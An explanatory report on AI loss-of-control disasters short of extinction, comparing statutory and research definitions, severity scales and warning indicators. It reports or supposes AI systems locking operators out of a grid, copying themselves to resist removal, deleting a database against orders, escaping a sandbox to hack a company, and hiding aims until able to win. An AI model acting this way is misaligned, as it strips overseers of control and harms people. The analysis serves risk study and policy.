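# AI loss-of-control disasters short of existential catastrophe

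## Loss of control, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

An AI loss-of-control disaster is an event in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and grave harm follows. Much of the writing on the subject concerns the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. A wide range of less extreme disasters could kill thousands or even millions of people and still leave a world able to recover. Industrial accidents such as the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal and the 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl are precedents for the lower end of this range.

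In a hypothetical case, a utility puts AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, in charge of a regional power grid. The agents start opening circuit breakers and lock the operators out. The region loses electricity for two weeks, and thousands of people die in hospitals and unheated homes. Engineers then disconnect the agents, repair the damage and restore service.

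This event is plainly a disaster, and most people would call it a loss of control. It is probably not a global catastrophe, and certainly not an existential one. Loss of control, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe measure different things, so they are not three points on a single scale of badness.

### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential catastrophe in 2002, as one that either wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions depend on what humanity can still achieve afterwards, so the number of deaths matters only through its effect on that.

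*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes three forms of existential catastrophe. The first is extinction. The second is irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it, though people could still be healthy and materially comfortable. Ord calls the third form unrecoverable dystopia, a somewhat broader term because it also includes bad futures run by humans.

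A disaster can therefore be enormous without being existential. Sienicki and Sienicki give three conditions for this, all of which must be met: humans survive, they keep or can restore enough of civilisation's capacity, and they keep or can recover meaningful agency. The blackout easily meets all three. A plague that killed half the world's population would also meet them if the survivors could rebuild, even if what they rebuilt did not resemble the present. A permanent loss of human influence would be existential even if nobody died, because it would not meet the third condition.

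The definition requires permanence, which nobody can observe at the time. Calling an event existential therefore means predicting that recovery will never come, and people living through a deep collapse might not know whether it was permanent. For the same reason, evidence that AI could cause severe disruption doesn't establish that it could cause an existential catastrophe. The second claim also requires explaining why intervention, adaptation and rebuilding would all fail.

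### Global catastrophe

Section 821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk, the next category down, as the risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress enacted this definition in December 2022 and ordered a federal assessment of such risks, which the American research organisation RAND (2024) carried out for the Department of Homeland Security.

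The phrase "set back" suggests a civilisation that can move forward again, but the definition has no upper limit, so an event that ended civilisation would also meet it. A global catastrophe is therefore one from which humanity may or may not recover. The same section defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". This is much narrower than Ord's definition because it excludes irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, which could count only as global catastrophes under the statute. The term "existential risk" therefore covers different outcomes in American law and in the philosophical literature.

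The blackout fits a third statutory term better. A "catastrophic incident" is a natural or man-made disaster that brings extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption to an area. Two weeks without power and thousands of deaths would surely meet that test, but would hardly set back human civilisation as a whole. The boundary is blurred, however, because Section 821 also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" in a combined entry, which covers threats that could cause systemic failure of critical infrastructure and gives accidents with emerging technologies as an example. Read literally, that entry could include the failure of a regional grid. It probably makes more sense to read it as requiring global harm, as the name implies.

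### Loss of control

There is more disagreement about what counts as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus on how capable the AI must be, whether people must lose control or only oversight, or whether they can regain control. The last question matters most for disasters that humanity survives.

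The loosest definition is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They include acting contrary to instructions, deviating from rules set by operators, and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Only the seventh mentions harm, and none mentions regaining control. A shop's chatbot that offered a discount its owner had forbidden would qualify. That seems far too broad for defining a disaster. The breadth is easier to defend in the bill itself, which would create a federal testing programme to collect data on how likely such incidents are, because small failures are useful data for that purpose as well as large ones.

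The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, as reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses "loss of control" for the risks that arise when humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. This definition too applies whether or not they can regain that ability. Stix and colleagues point out that, on this wording, some losses of control have arguably happened already. Their example is a coding system that deleted a company's entire production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The user could not reliably direct the system, though regaining control was simple. The Code is narrower in another respect, because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Being hard or impossible to reverse is only a "contributing" characteristic of systemic risks, not a required one.

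Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) emphasize consequences in their RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Their definition doesn't specify whether control can be recovered, but they advise developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, which would be pointless if a loss of control were always final.

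The strictest of the main definitions comes from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts. The first edition, of January 2025, required that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues observed that this wording left it unclear whether a loss of control counted if recovery was very difficult but possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", so a loss of control can now meet the definition even if people recover from it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses "no clear path".

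The new wording requires regaining control to be extremely costly, however much damage the event does, and this has a puzzling result in the blackout example. Suppose the engineers had cut the agents off within an hour by unplugging their servers, then spent two weeks replacing burnt-out transformers. Thousands would still have died, but on a literal reading the event would not be a loss of control, because control was easy to regain. It clearly would be one if the agents had copied themselves across the grid's computers and the engineers had needed the full two weeks, and a deliberate shutdown of neighbouring regions, to remove them. The Code of Practice covers both versions.

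Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases emergency planning on whether recovery is "extremely costly" or "impossible". Where recovery is possible, governments need plans to contain the system and then eliminate the threat before they lift the containment. Where recovery is impossible, a response plan is useless, and governments can only harden infrastructure beforehand, so that recovery from the same event would be "extremely costly" instead. This is a good practical reason to include both kinds of event in one definition, since the right investment can move an event from one kind to the other.

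The definitions also differ on how humans lose control. In *active* loss of control, an AI system works to undermine human control. Loss of control is *passive* when people hand over decisions until they no longer exercise any real oversight. The section on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the active kind, whereas the Singapore Consensus includes both.

This report uses "loss of control" in the broad sense, to mean a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, whether or not they later regain that ability. A definition that required permanence would exclude recoverable disasters. An *intermediate disaster* is a loss-of-control event that does at least as much harm as a major industrial disaster and from which humanity recovers. This category covers a wide range of harm. Stix and colleagues divide the whole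 range of loss of control into three degrees, by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop.

### How a disaster comes about and how it ends

Loss of control is one way a disaster can come about, and existential catastrophe is one way it can end. Safety engineers already separate causes from outcomes. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply to AI a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries, in which a *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm and a *loss* is the harm itself. They note that, on the more common view, loss of control is a hazard. Because the cause and the outcome can vary separately, a disaster can involve loss of control, existential catastrophe, both or neither.

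| | Humanity recovers | Humanity's long-term potential is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| **People lose control of the AI** | AI agents black out a region for two weeks; engineers restore service | An AI system takes power from humanity permanently, or kills everyone |
| **People keep control of the AI** | Attackers order an obedient AI system to black out the same region; engineers restore service | A small group uses obedient AI systems to impose a tyranny that never ends |

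The two blackouts could be identical in deaths, duration and cost, but in the second, attackers intended the blackout and the AI followed their instructions. Better control over AI would have prevented only the first, and might have made the AI more reliable for the attackers in the second.

The upper left cell also includes events far too small to count as intermediate disasters. In 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The incident meets the Senate bill's definition in several ways, but it never threatened humanity's prospects.

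The tyranny is the case that people most often overlook. Its rulers command the AI, so the systems are not "outside of anyone's control", as the International AI Safety Report's definition requires. Nor is the Code's definition met, since humans can still direct the systems and shut them down. The Code lists risks from concentration of power separately. Yet if the regime is permanent, nearly everyone has lost all influence over the future with no way to win it back, which is an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Such a regime might last even though past tyrannies did not, because past tyrants depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them, and obedient AI systems could remove that dependence. Whether they would is an open question, but the definitions do not rule out an existential catastrophe without loss of control.

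A better objection is that the two columns and the two rows are not fully independent, and they do overlap. Barrett and colleagues report a minority view that losing control of an AI is a harm in itself, whatever follows. And if humanity as a whole permanently lost control of the AI systems that run its civilisation, that loss would surely itself be permanent disempowerment. But loss of control does not have to be permanent or affect humanity as a whole. The term also covers people being unable, for now, to steer a particular system, which is a fair description of the blackout.

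A permanent loss of control need not be an existential catastrophe. A self-copying AI program might be impossible to remove from the internet but do little except waste computing power. Control over it would be lost for good, but humanity's future would be intact. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases where control is impossible to regain will not always end in extinction or catastrophe, but expects most of them to lock humanity into a worse future indefinitely. A temporary loss of control can also lead to existential catastrophe. For example, engineers might regain complete control of an AI system by shutting it down, but only an hour after it had released a pathogen that went on to kill everyone.

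The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "loss of control" of a model and harm from a catastrophic risk as separate kinds of critical safety incident, so either would count without the other. The text does not define loss of control, which is a serious gap because existing definitions vary.

### Misalignment and pure malfunction

People can lose control of an AI system because it is misaligned or because it malfunctions. A system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent, which had become competent at pursuing the wrong goal, ignored it and went to the old location. Stix and colleagues use *pure malfunction* to mean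 any failure that does not come from misalignment. The grid agents would be misaligned if they cut the power because they had learned to prioritize a stable network over supplying electricity. If they had exactly the goal the utility wanted but opened the wrong breakers because of a corrupted sensor feed, that would be a pure malfunction. The test is whether the system was pursuing an unintended aim, though the line can blur because any breakdown conflicts with somebody's intentions in a loose sense. Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions might occur even if researchers solved the alignment problem completely, because nobody can guarantee in advance that a complex system will never break.

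## Measuring the range between a minor failure and extinction

An AI system that malfunctions or pursues unintended aims can waste an afternoon's work at one company or cause human extinction. Most of the events that worry researchers would fall between these extremes, and comparing them requires a measure of severity. Stix and colleagues built one by collecting scenarios written by others, estimating each one's cost in dollars, and sorting them into three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* covers events that do some harm but are easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with extinction as the main example.

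### From 130 works to twelve scenarios

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and applied three filters. The first selected scenarios, meaning passages that narrated the events leading up to an outcome or explained in detail how an AI system could cause it. The second kept scenarios that fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the EU Code of Practice, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. Most of the works never used the term "loss of control", so the researchers had to judge the fit themselves. Forty scenarios passed both filters. The third removed scenarios that were too vague for the researchers to estimate their cost, which left 12.

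Stix and colleagues found existing estimates for the same or a very similar event for half of the 12 scenarios, and made rough calculations for the rest. In one scenario, an AI security system locks administrators out of critical systems across the United States, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and the AI resists removal. They compared this to a severe hurricane hitting the whole country at once. Hurricane Maria did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual output in 2017, and the same share of the American economy would be $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation from Hurricane Sandy gave $1.28 trillion. They used the average, $13.3 trillion.

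The boundary between Deviation and Bounded comes from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, a 2011 exercise in which the U.S. Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided which incidents would count as national-level events. Its highest economic threshold was $1 billion in losses, for cyberattacks on data, which is about $1.4 billion after inflation. The boundary between Bounded and Strict is existential catastrophe. Eight scenarios fell between these boundaries and are Bounded, four end in extinction and are Strict, and none fell below $1.4 billion.

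### A logarithmic scale of damage

The estimated costs run from $3 billion to more than $500 trillion, which is too wide a range for an ordinary graph. Stix and colleagues therefore converted each figure into a score:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

On the scale, a loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The top is just above the estimate used for human extinction, $543.5 trillion. That estimate is the average of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and a 2004 estimate of $600 trillion by the American judge Richard Posner, who valued each life at $50,000.

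The logarithm of the $1.4 billion boundary is 9.15 and that of $550 trillion is 14.74, so the boundary scores 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or 62. A loss of $1 trillion scores about 81, and a loss of $275 trillion about 98. The table shows all twelve cost estimates and the scores calculated from the formula.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks financial systems and steals money | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
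| An AI email assistant makes many Americans anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion | 66 | Bounded |
| AIs managing power grids cause long blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| AI-directed forces set off an arms race and skirmishes in Southeast Asia | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
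| An AI helps terrorist groups release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down a runaway network of automated companies, and decades of hardship follow | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI releases a virus that kills 2 to 2.8 billion people | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

Halving a loss of any size lowers its score by 100 × log₁₀(2) / 14.74, or about two points, so a disaster costing half the maximum still scores 98. A score of 50 corresponds to only about $23 million. The scale can also hide large uncertainty, as in the hurricane comparison, where two estimates that differ by a factor of twenty have scores only nine points apart.

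A logarithmic scale is a sensible way to plot such different figures, and it keeps them in the right order. It misleads only if someone reads the points as amounts of harm. The virus that kills more than two billion people scores about four and a half points below extinction, and the anxious email users score about four and a half points above the lower boundary. The gaps match because the higher cost in each pair is about 4.5 times the lower one, but the first gap represents far more harm. The scores also depend on where the scale starts. If it had begun at $1 million instead of $1, the lower boundary would score 36, not 62. Stix and colleagues call the units arbitrary, and their three degrees depend on the boundaries, not the scores.

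### What a single dollar figure leaves out

Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios on a graph of severity against persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun, which includes preventing the AI system from acting further and interrupting the process it has already started. They use economic cost as a proxy for both, because worse disasters usually cost more, and so do longer ones, as research on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions has found. But the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately, so they use the same dollar figure on both axes. Every point therefore lies on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no information.

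They consider the two quantities roughly equivalent for their own twelve scenarios, but in other cases the two could differ greatly. If an AI system launched one nuclear missile at a city and its operators disconnected it a minute later, hundreds of thousands of people could die in an event with very little persistence. If persistence were inferred from the amount of harm, this event would rank among the most persistent disasters as well as the most severe.

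Persistence also differs from recovery. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, as opposed to standing the fallen ones back up. But their upper boundary, existential catastrophe, depends on whether civilisation can ever recover, which neither axis measures. For example, a short attack that destroyed civilisation's ability to rebuild might be easy to interrupt but impossible to recover from.

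The estimates also cover very different periods. In the automated-companies scenario, the shutdown leads to "decades of economic dislocation". Stix and colleagues count this as a one-time loss of 15% of world output, the size of the fall between 1929 and 1932, and call the result extremely conservative. Ignoring growth and discounting, if the same loss recurred every year for 20 years, the total would be $334 trillion and the score 98.5. After 33 years, the total would exceed their figure for extinction, although most of humanity would still be alive. The estimate for the email scenario counts one year of medical costs, although in the story it takes years for everyone to notice the problem.

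Deaths can add very little to the total in a calculation like this if each life is given a low value. Stix and colleagues value undelivered electricity at $10,000 or more per megawatt-hour, so the two-week regional blackout would cost about $44 billion if it affected ten million people who use electricity at the average American rate. If 5,000 people died and each life were valued at $50,000, the deaths would add $250 million, less than 1% of the total. U.S. government agencies typically value a life at more than $10 million, which would add at least $50 billion and more than double the cost. The event is Bounded either way, but its position within the category depends heavily on the value assigned to a life, which has little to do with AI.

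The choice of scenarios also affects the results. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented, because its cost is far easier to estimate than that of most other outcomes. All four extinction scenarios share a single estimate, while 28 of the 40 loss-of-control scenarios lacked enough detail to be included. The eight-to-four split is therefore no evidence of how likely the outcomes are, and only weak evidence of how often people write about them. It does support the claim that writers on loss of control have described serious disasters short of extinction in some detail.

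Stix and colleagues also infer that "loss of control" should not include Deviation, because none of the concrete scenarios cost less than $1.4 billion. This argument is weaker, because they searched works about the implications of future AI progress, and few people who write about that would describe the deletion of a database. The exact boundary is also debatable. The 2011 assessment set a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so an AI that did $500 million of damage to power stations would far exceed that threshold and still count as a Deviation.

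The most serious omission is disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues exclude as too uncertain for their method. Yet two of the four Strict scenarios come from arguments about disempowerment by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joe Carlsmith. Dung defined permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, and thought extinction was its most likely form. Carlsmith called extinction one salient route to disempowerment. Stix and colleagues treated both scenarios as extinction in their estimates, so none of the twelve estimates covers a future in which people survive but are disempowered.

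Stix and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that none of the boundaries is exact and that the upper one is illustrative, because they found no numerical definition of existential catastrophe. They also say that economic cost may not be the best proxy, and suggest that later researchers could measure effects on health or wellbeing instead. In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, they describe the taxonomy as "approximate rather than numerically sharp". The taxonomy is meant to give policymakers a vocabulary so that they neither overreact to minor failures nor under-prepare for serious crises. For that purpose, the three verbal descriptions matter more than the scores.

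### Four hard cases

Suppose a self-copying program that nobody can remove wastes $50 million of computing power a year and does nothing else. If it is classified by cumulative cost, it is a Deviation for 28 years and then becomes Bounded, although the program hasn't changed. It fits none of the verbal descriptions, because it is too hard to contain to be a Deviation and does too little damage to be Bounded or Strict.

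Barrett and colleagues report the view that loss of control is also a psychological harm in itself. If so, the program does some harm beyond the wasted computing, but it's unclear how much. It seems best to call the event minor and record separately that nobody can stop the program, because that would matter a great deal if its behaviour ever changed.

Permanent disempowerment without deaths is harder to score. If people grow richer while they lose their influence, the economic loss is zero or negative and the formula gives no score, even though this is an existential catastrophe and should be classed as Strict. Researchers could try to price lost influence by asking people what they would pay to keep it, but the answers would depend on how much money people had and how well they understood what they were losing.

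Loss of control may not involve a distinct event whose damage can be estimated. Barrett and colleagues distinguish *decisive* loss of control, a quick and overt takeover, from *accumulative* loss of control, in which vulnerabilities build up until something triggers the loss. Stix and colleagues similarly call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when they lost it. A method that starts from the damage done by an event will tend to miss such a gradual process until very late.

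A pandemic that killed a billion people before humanity recovered would be Bounded. At $50,000 a life, the deaths would cost $50 trillion, which scores 93. This classification is right if the upper boundary is about permanence, though many readers will find it strange to put the worst disaster in history in the same category as a $3 billion theft. The category is too wide, with an upper limit in dollars nearly 400,000 times its lower one. Stix and colleagues expect further research to divide it more finely. If a life were valued above $550,000, a billion deaths would cost more than the top of the scale, unless the estimate for extinction rose proportionally.

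In the last case, AI-run infrastructure fails across the world, and forty years later the survivors still have no power grids or large factories. The collapse was Bounded if their grandchildren rebuild and Strict if nobody ever does. The damage up to year forty is the same either way, so measuring it can't show which category applies. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, failing to recover by a given date doesn't prove that a loss is permanent. Unless the survivors have reason to think recovery will remain impossible, such as the loss of essential knowledge, they can only give a probability. If they put the chance of eventual rebuilding at 70%, they should say the collapse has a 30% chance of being existential rather than assign it to either category.

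### Measuring power, evidence or outcomes instead

Besides damage, one could also measure how powerful an AI system would have to be to cause a disaster. Bostrom had defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) added a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala defined a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and kill at least ten million people.

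The distinction helps explain why a misaligned AI might cause a disaster that humanity survives. Sotala argued that an AI with rivals can't wait indefinitely to act, because another AI might move first. It could therefore act on poor odds if it expected them to get worse. In one of Sotala's examples, several such systems defect early and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The argument was an objection to a common view that a capable AI would hide its aims until it was sure of winning, which would make the first open conflict decisive.

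But an AI's power doesn't determine how a disaster ends. An AI that destroyed humanity and itself in the same attack would cause extinction without dominating the world. Sotala also counts a gradual takeover as a *major* advantage, not a *decisive* one. In that scenario, people come to depend on AI systems that end up making all the decisions. A threshold of ten million deaths also excludes the blackout and any accident on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl. If each life is valued at $50,000, ten million deaths would score 79 on Stix and colleagues' scale, 17 points above the start of Bounded loss of control.

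The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed warning levels that mostly grade evidence. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats. They chose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends mainly on where these indicators appear and how often.

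| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators anywhere |
| 1, low | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
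| 5, emergency | Failed controls, ineffective corrections, harm at scale |

On Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' scale, harm first becomes a criterion at level 4, where it must be measurable but has no minimum size. Many of the criteria are alternatives, so meeting one can be enough. The 2026 breakout by OpenAI's models arguably meets one level 4 criterion, autonomous operation outside intended limits in a way that undermines safety mechanisms. In Stix and colleagues' taxonomy, it would almost certainly be a Deviation. These results are compatible because an incident that does little harm can be strong evidence of a serious problem. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

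In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether the situation can, in theory, be reversed. This is a narrower test than whether humanity can recover. The chart has a line beyond which people cannot return AI systems to a safe state "without destructive measures". If engineers had to shut down neighbouring regions to remove the grid agents, the event would be past that line, even if power returned two weeks later.

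The levels could also be low just before a disaster, because most of the indicators are signs of misalignment and a pure malfunction might show none of them. A low level therefore offers some reassurance about the risk of misalignment but very little about the risk of malfunction. For example, if a corrupted sensor feed made the grid agents open the wrong breakers, thousands of people could die without any earlier scheming, deception or resistance to shutdown.

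Sienicki and Sienicki treat existential catastrophe as a "family of endpoints" and assess survival, civilisational capacity and human agency separately instead of on a single scale. The three need not share a unit, and no formula combines them into a total. This makes it simple to describe both disempowerment without deaths, where only agency is lost, and a billion deaths followed by recovery, where none of the three is permanently lost.

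Analysts can estimate a probability for each endpoint, but combining them requires knowing how the endpoints overlap. Suppose that after some AI disaster, humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, a 90% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent loss of agency. Multiplying the three gives a 68% chance of avoiding all of them, but only if the endpoints are independent. They aren't, because extinction would also end civilisation and human agency. If every irreversible collapse also involves permanent loss of agency, the chance of avoiding all three is 80%. With no assumptions about overlap, it could be anywhere from 65% to 80%.

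This approach is clearly better than a dollar figure for marking the boundary with existential catastrophe, but it is much less useful for measuring disasters below it. Neither the blackout nor the billion-death pandemic reaches any of the three endpoints, so both get the same classification. Sienicki and Sienicki also set no numerical threshold for collapse or calibrated scale for agency, and they accept that judging how much agency remains means deciding whose influence counts.

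Intermediate disasters probably need several separate measurements. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites a framework, based on standards and legislation, with eleven dimensions of harm, including severity, scope, reversibility and timeframe. Even four measurements would show the main differences. For the blackout, they might be 5,000 deaths, $44 billion in lost electricity, two weeks to stop the harm and a full recovery of service. For the program that nobody can remove, they would be no deaths, $50 million a year, no known way to stop it and little damage to repair. A government could then see that it needs backup power and emergency care for the blackout, and research into how to remove the program.

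## What laws and company policies count as catastrophic

Legislators usually choose a single level of harm, call the risk of exceeding it "catastrophic", and require AI developers to manage that risk. Most thresholds in current rules are at or near the bottom of the range of intermediate disasters, so an event could exceed them many times over without threatening humanity's future.

### California's SB 53

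California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

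- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Summaries of the law often get this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the level of harm and the kinds of conduct as alternatives, but the statute requires both. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* mentions only deaths, although serious injuries count equally. If a model acting alone hacked a chemical plant and caused a leak that seriously injured 51 people, the incident would qualify even if nobody died.

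The dollar threshold is slightly below the $1.4 billion at which Stix and colleagues' Bounded category begins. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares does not count, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). Without that exclusion, an embarrassing but harmless incident could count as catastrophic because investors sold a developer's stock.

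The words "single incident" exclude much more. A model that made millions of people anxious over several years would probably not meet the definition, even if their medical bills were very high. A gradual and permanent loss of human influence that killed nobody would probably not meet it either, although it would be an existential catastrophe.

The regional blackout would qualify if the grid agents ran on a frontier model, because they locked the operators out and thousands of people died. A pure malfunction is harder to classify. If a corrupted sensor feed led the agents to open the wrong breakers, and the operators could have overruled them but noticed too late, the same 5,000 deaths might not count as the result of a catastrophic risk. The model would not obviously have "evaded" anyone's control, and murder and assault generally require a guilty state of mind.

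SB 53 has a lower threshold for reporting. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a *critical safety incident* within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury to even one person. Loss of control probably includes the malfunction, though the act does not define the term.

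### Other laws and official definitions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has almost exactly the same definition as California's law. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's thresholds, list of conduct and main exclusions, but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. The Senate's original text used the term "critical harm" and required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages.

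The amendment lowered the casualty threshold but also reduced the obligations that depended on it. The original act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The final version focuses on transparency and reporting, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

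No federal law sets a threshold of this kind. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires no minimum harm, and the existing federal definition of *global* catastrophic risk requires far greater harm than California's definition does.

The EU Code of Practice requires a systemic risk to have a significant impact but sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. It names four such risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. How quickly a developer must report an incident depends partly on the type of harm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists a deadline of two days for "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Read literally, the two-day deadline would not apply to the blackout, because engineers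 restore the power.

For China, Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Their definition is not Chinese law, but they say it is consistent with both SB 53 and the most severe tier in China's natural disaster relief plan. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 supports the comparison with natural disasters, since it lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

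In *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposes that an "AI disaster" is one that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope". techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* reproduces the definition. Because it depends on the resources of the people affected, the same hospital failure could be an AI disaster on a remote island and an ordinary emergency in a large city. This is a sensible way to decide who needs outside help, but a developer can hardly use it to test a model before release, when nobody knows where a failure will happen.

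### Two thresholds at one company

OpenAI has two thresholds in two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU Code. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. This wording omits the serious injuries that California's law counts, though the figures are examples of severe harm rather than a complete definition.

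OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the gravest risks, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, this threshold is at least 40 times higher in casualties and 200 times higher in dollars. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The blackout would meet it because of the deaths, but not because of the $44 billion of undelivered electricity.

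OpenAI still used the higher threshold on 1 September 2026, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The figures may change, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, also gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, based its thresholds on what a model could do and did not set a number of casualties. Brookings notes that SB 53 applies to both companies. Each must therefore publish a framework for managing risks at California's threshold, even if its own policy defines them differently.

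### From 50 people to 800 million

Some researchers reserve the word "catastrophic" for far larger events. In their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use it for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today, but still allow eventual recovery.

| Source | Term | Minimum harm | Would the blackout count? |
|---|---|---|---|
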